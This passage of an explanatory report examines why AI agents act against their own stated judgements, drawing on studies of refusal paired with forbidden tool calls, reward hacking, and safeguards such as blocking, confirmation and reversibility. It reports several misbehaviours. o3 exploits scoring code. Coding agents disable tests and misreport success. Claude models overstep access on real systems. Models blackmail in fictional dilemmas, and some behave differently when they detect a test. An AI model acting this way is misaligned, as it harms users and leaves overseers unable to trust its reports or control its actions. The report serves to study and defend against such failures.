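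Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that many failures on long tasks are failures of execution like this. They gave models the plan and the facts they needed, leaving only the steps to carry out. Larger models completed many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text before them contained their earlier mistakes. Making a model larger did not solve this problem, but letting it reason before answering reduced it.

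The formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it can notice and repair its mistakes. If the agent repairs nine out of ten, 99% accuracy per step is as good as 99.9%. But the formula treats all steps alike, and a single mistake, such as the garbled bet in *KellyBench*, can do far more harm than the rest.

### Telling the explanations apart

Accumulated slips cannot explain the results on buttons, two-action games or calculators, because those failures are common on single decisions. The failures are also too systematic, since a model making random slips would press many different wrong buttons, whereas Gemma 2 mostly pressed the best one it had already tried. Slips are a better explanation when an agent does well on each step in isolation but fails more often as the task gets longer.

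The borrowed reasoning in the grid experiment and the yes-or-no answers about tools are both strong evidence that written reasoning influences action, because if it had no influence, changing it would not change what the model does. It is still plausible that a belief a model reports in reply to a separate question played no part in its choice. This may be what happened with the three walls.

For decisions made without reasoning, the best explanation is that correct information inside the model has too little influence on the action. An outside program that acted on the probes' readings often did much better than the models. The size of the effect is uncertain because the probes were trained on the correct answers, and some of the models' losses came from failing to account for the payoffs or from a bias toward the letter A.

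A model that reasons before acting can contradict itself within its written reasoning, as when Gemma 2 wrote down infinite scores and then called 1.47 the highest. Researchers who compare only the calculation with the final action will miss this, so they also need to check whether the action follows from the last conclusion the model wrote.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of commercial models. The tasks were also very simple. The 58% rate of greedy choices comes from a 2024 model, so it is not a reliable estimate for current models.

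Cheng and colleagues repeated only their probe analysis on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. As in the smaller models, the patterns that predicted tool need and tool use were almost unrelated at the point where the model produces its answer. But these patterns can differ even if the model bases its decision to use a tool on whether it needs one.

Sobotka and colleagues tested newer commercial models by comparing their play with their stated beliefs, which requires no access to the models' internals. The gap between the two was narrower than in the open models, but it remained. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions and reopened when the researchers added a third. A newer model may therefore pass the simplest version of a test but fail a slightly harder one.

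The failures to abstain and the stock-ordering results suggest that recent models still have related problems on harder tasks, though poor forecasts or badly calibrated confidence may explain part of the loss there. Greater accuracy alone will not eliminate accumulated errors, because people also give better models longer tasks. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step, on a task with ten times as many steps, has about the same chance of finishing without an error.

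## What this means for aligning AI agents

An agent that correctly reports a congested port and then orders too little stock loses its owner some money. A similar gap could do more harm if the judgement concerned right and wrong, such as whether the agent may open a patient's file. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and much of the evidence about it consists of what models write. That suggests a short argument:

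1. Much of the evidence that a model is aligned concerns what it says or how it reasons.
2. What a model says and what it does can differ.
3. Good answers and good reasoning therefore do not, by themselves, show that a model will act safely.

The conclusion follows from the premises but is modest. A model's statements could still be strong evidence about its actions if the two rarely differ, and the argument would matter less if developers already tested actions directly.

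### How much of the evidence is about words

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when a company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Most public tests of this kind score what the model writes. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks in which the overwhelming majority did this. The survey found none that checked both whether a model refused in words and whether it used a forbidden tool.

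*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the environments Anthropic used to teach its Claude 4 models to avoid harm were conversations without tools. That training had worked for chatbots but was not enough for agents.

Developers now test agents' actions as well as their judgements. For example, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes tests at OpenAI in which an agent meets a warning or a restriction during a long task and has to decide what to do. The premise therefore fits public benchmarks and older training better than it fits the largest developers' current practice.

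### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that refuse a request in words also avoid carrying it out. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for things the rules forbade, such as a set of patients' records. Most requests used known tricks for getting past safety training. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to make a forbidden tool call and, separately, whether its final message refused the request.

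All six models sometimes did both. Even when the instructions told models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, 219 runs, or about 5%, combined a refusal with a forbidden call. Refusals were often less reliable when the instructions urged models to use their tools freely. These are the results for four of the models under those instructions:

| Model | Forbidden call, all runs | Forbidden call, runs with a refusal |
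|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 34% |
| GLM-4.7 | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 79% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused, it was almost three-quarters less likely than usual to have made a forbidden call, but a refusal from GPT-5.2 provided almost no evidence of what the model had done.

These figures probably overstate the contradiction. The tool calls came before the final message, so a model that read a file and then declined to pass on its contents would count as both refusing and acting. In a third of the runs, a program also blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. A model that then reported it couldn't help would count too. The published percentages imply roughly 1,000 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call, of which 511 came from the two-thirds of runs without blocking. The rate was therefore about 6% without blocking and 11% with it.

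Comparisons between the models can also mislead. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in only 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mainly rewards what models write, so it only partly affects how they choose tools. Their experiment did not examine the models' internals, so this remains a hypothesis. Written instructions did affect tool use. Telling the models to check authorisation improved all six, and raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%.

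Two other studies compare models' stated values with their behaviour. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that six models' stated values matched their actions poorly, and that the gap varied between cultures and topics. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios to compare the values that models expressed with the dialogue they then wrote, and found that the two consistently differed, even when the models reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. The "actions" in both studies are text, so the studies are weaker evidence about agents with real tools.

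### Knowing that users would object

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a clearer example of a model acting against its own stated judgement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. In one case, o3 had to write a fast program but returned an answer that the scoring code had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

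How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks and in every run on one task from another collection.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to exploit the scoring in 16 of 20 runs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's finding that it did so in 19 of 20 runs when the prompt also told it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase could easily be due to chance. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs.

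METR asked o3 about the user's intention after o3 had made its plan, so o3 may not have considered that intention while planning. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that it had done what the user wanted. METR also notes that models may treat a test as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome.

Some agents object to an action and then take it anyway, even in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then disabled them. In about 2% of the sessions, the agent severely misrepresented its success.

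In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar overstepping on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and worked around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases support the second premise less directly than METR's tests do, because an action alone does not show whether the agent had judged it to be wrong.

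### Three causes behind the same outcome

In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to update a set of software tests. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and announced that it had converted the tests. Someone who saw only the missing test could explain it in at least three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | What would probably change the behaviour | Suitable remedy |
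|---|---|---|
| The agent knows what is right but cannot do it | An easier task or better tools | Practice, better tools, or ordinary code that carries out the decision |
| Training rewarded something else, such as passing tests by any means | Closing the loophole | A reward that matches what users want |
| The stated reasoning hides what the agent is aiming at | Changing what it really aims at, but not merely its stated reason | Evidence that doesn't depend on its words, and limits on what it can do |

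Choosing the wrong remedy could waste effort or do harm. Better tools would help an agent with a hidden aim pursue it more effectively, and teaching ethics would do little for an agent that already knows it should not delete the test. The causes can also combine. METR suggests that o3 may have exploited the scoring more often on one set of tasks partly because those tasks were harder, in which case lack of skill made a bad habit worse.

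A good outcome can also hide bad conduct. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied agents that worked together but represented different people or organisations. An agent could deliver a correct document while leaking confidential information to the other side. Some agents also wrongly reported that nobody had provided a file. Without the logs, an observer could not tell whether this was a mistake or a lie.

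To find the cause of an action, investigators have to change something and see whether the action changes. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic altered the evidence and re-ran three of the models from points in the original records. The incidents had looked similar, but their causes seemed to differ.

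Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This was mostly a failure of judgement, since the model acted on a mistaken belief that it had permission.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When there were clearer signs that the systems it was attacking were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief was probably not the main reason for its actions. Anthropic had at first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic now regrets making such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

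Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and it attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. Even Mythos 5 is not a clear case of a hidden aim, since evidence from inside the model only weakly suggested that its statements differed from its internal state. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

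Reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### When training on words changes actions

Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching a model to talk well about ethics can change what it does. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it acted as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different kinds of example and measured how often it took the harmful option. A token is a word or part of a word:

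| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An agent declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

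The advice examples contained only conversation, yet they changed how the model used its tools. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

In other experiments, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after models were trained on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Among models trained on such documents, those that gave better answers to open questions about their values also tended to blackmail less, so their answers were useful evidence of how they would act.

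This weakens the second premise but not the conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues learned that training on advice had worked by testing the model's actions. Their results also show how such a test can mislead. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of harmful actions in the test but did not improve results on separate audits. The model trained on advice did better on both the test and the audits.

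Other experiments suggest that alignment training can carry over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Models given the same alignment training could then adopt different values depending on the specification, and the method substantially reduced harmful actions by agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models.

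Yet in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true if how well training generalizes depends on what it teaches. Explanations of why behaviour is good seem to generalize better than examples of it in one kind of situation, which seem to generalize poorly.

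Explanations are not enough either. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has applied their methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which should include Opus 4.7, one of the models in the security incidents. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on blackmail, but a later post on its Alignment Science Blog describes agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if the training environments encourage it.

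### Testing and training what agents do

The simplest remedy is to score actions as well as answers. This can be cheap, since Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on more than 17,000 runs with simulated tools. Making the test realistic is harder. Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A test score may therefore partly measure how well an agent guesses the purpose of the test.

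It is not yet clear how much newer models' awareness of being tested distorts their results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked this awareness to a choice the model made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. Developers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

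A test of actions should count good actions as well as bad ones. *Mind the GAP* includes legitimate requests, but it checks only whether a model makes a forbidden call while handling them, so a model that never did anything would get a perfect score.

Developers can also train the decision to act. Cartagena and Teixeira propose rewarding models for their tool calls as well as their text. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training conversations about harmful requests. Together, these changes improved agents' conduct by a small but significant amount, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. But training an action can damage the judgement behind it. In Aggarwal's experiment, a small model learned to decline unpredictable questions, but its stated probabilities got worse.

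None of this training helps if the reward is wrong. METR suggests repairing the scoring code when a model exploits it, because punishing the model addresses only the exploits that somebody detects. Repairs take continual work, since each new training environment may have its own flaws.

### Passing doubts along with an action

When an agent calls another program, its message could include how sure the agent is and what its belief is based on. The receiving program could then apply its own confidence threshold or ask for more evidence. In the more than 2,500 runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, no agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, so a wrong claim could pass unchallenged from one agent to the next.

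A required field for the source of permission might have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which had only assumed it had permission. But the field would be useless if the agent filled it in carelessly or dishonestly, and a confidence field would mislead if the model was overconfident. The receiving program would also have to use this information, which adds delay.

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that each tool's definition should specify whether the tool exposes personal data, what permission it needs and whether its effects are reversible. They have not tested the idea. The models in their experiment often called tools already described as holding sensitive data, so such labels might be more useful to the code that checks a call than to the model that makes it.

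### Blocking, confirming and undoing

A hard constraint works whether the agent is clumsy, badly trained or hiding its aim. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, blocking forbidden calls in all six models reduced the share of runs that exposed personal data, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. Anthropic believes that its security incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

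Constraints also have drawbacks. In 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests, the agent made a call that the rules forbade. Blocking such a call does not always spoil the task. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 had already found the one setting it needed when it made a call to fetch an entire configuration file. Cutting off web access during tests protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

Asking a person to confirm an action is more flexible. The same condition applies as for a critic that interrupts an agent: the harm that the check prevents has to outweigh the good actions it spoils. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible. Ten of the irreversible actions and ten of the reversible ones are harmful. An irreversible harm costs 200, a reversible one costs 5 to put right, and a good action is worth 10. Reviewing an action takes time worth 1. The reviewer stops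 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones:

| Rule | Cost of reviewing | Value of good actions stopped | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 1,000 | 490 | 1,640 | 150 |
| Confirm everything, with a tired reviewer who stops 50% of harmful actions | 1,000 | 490 | 1,025 | −465 |
| Confirm only irreversible actions | 100 | 45 | 1,600 | 1,455 |

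Requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions prevents nearly as much harm as requiring it for every action, with about a tenth of the burden. It also makes the reviewer less likely to tire and approve requests without reading them, much as nurses ignored most of the alerts from a warning system that went off often. When the reviewer is tired, confirming every action is worse than having no check.

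Making actions reversible can be better still. If engineers could make all ten of the harmful irreversible actions as easy to undo as the others, the harm from them would fall from 2,000 to 50, without any review. An agent could save a new version of a file instead of overwriting it, or hold each outgoing email for ten minutes. Saved versions take up storage, held emails arrive later, and somebody has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. Some actions cannot be undone at all. Once an agent has sent a medical record to the wrong person, nobody can make that person forget it, so the check has to come before the agent sends it.
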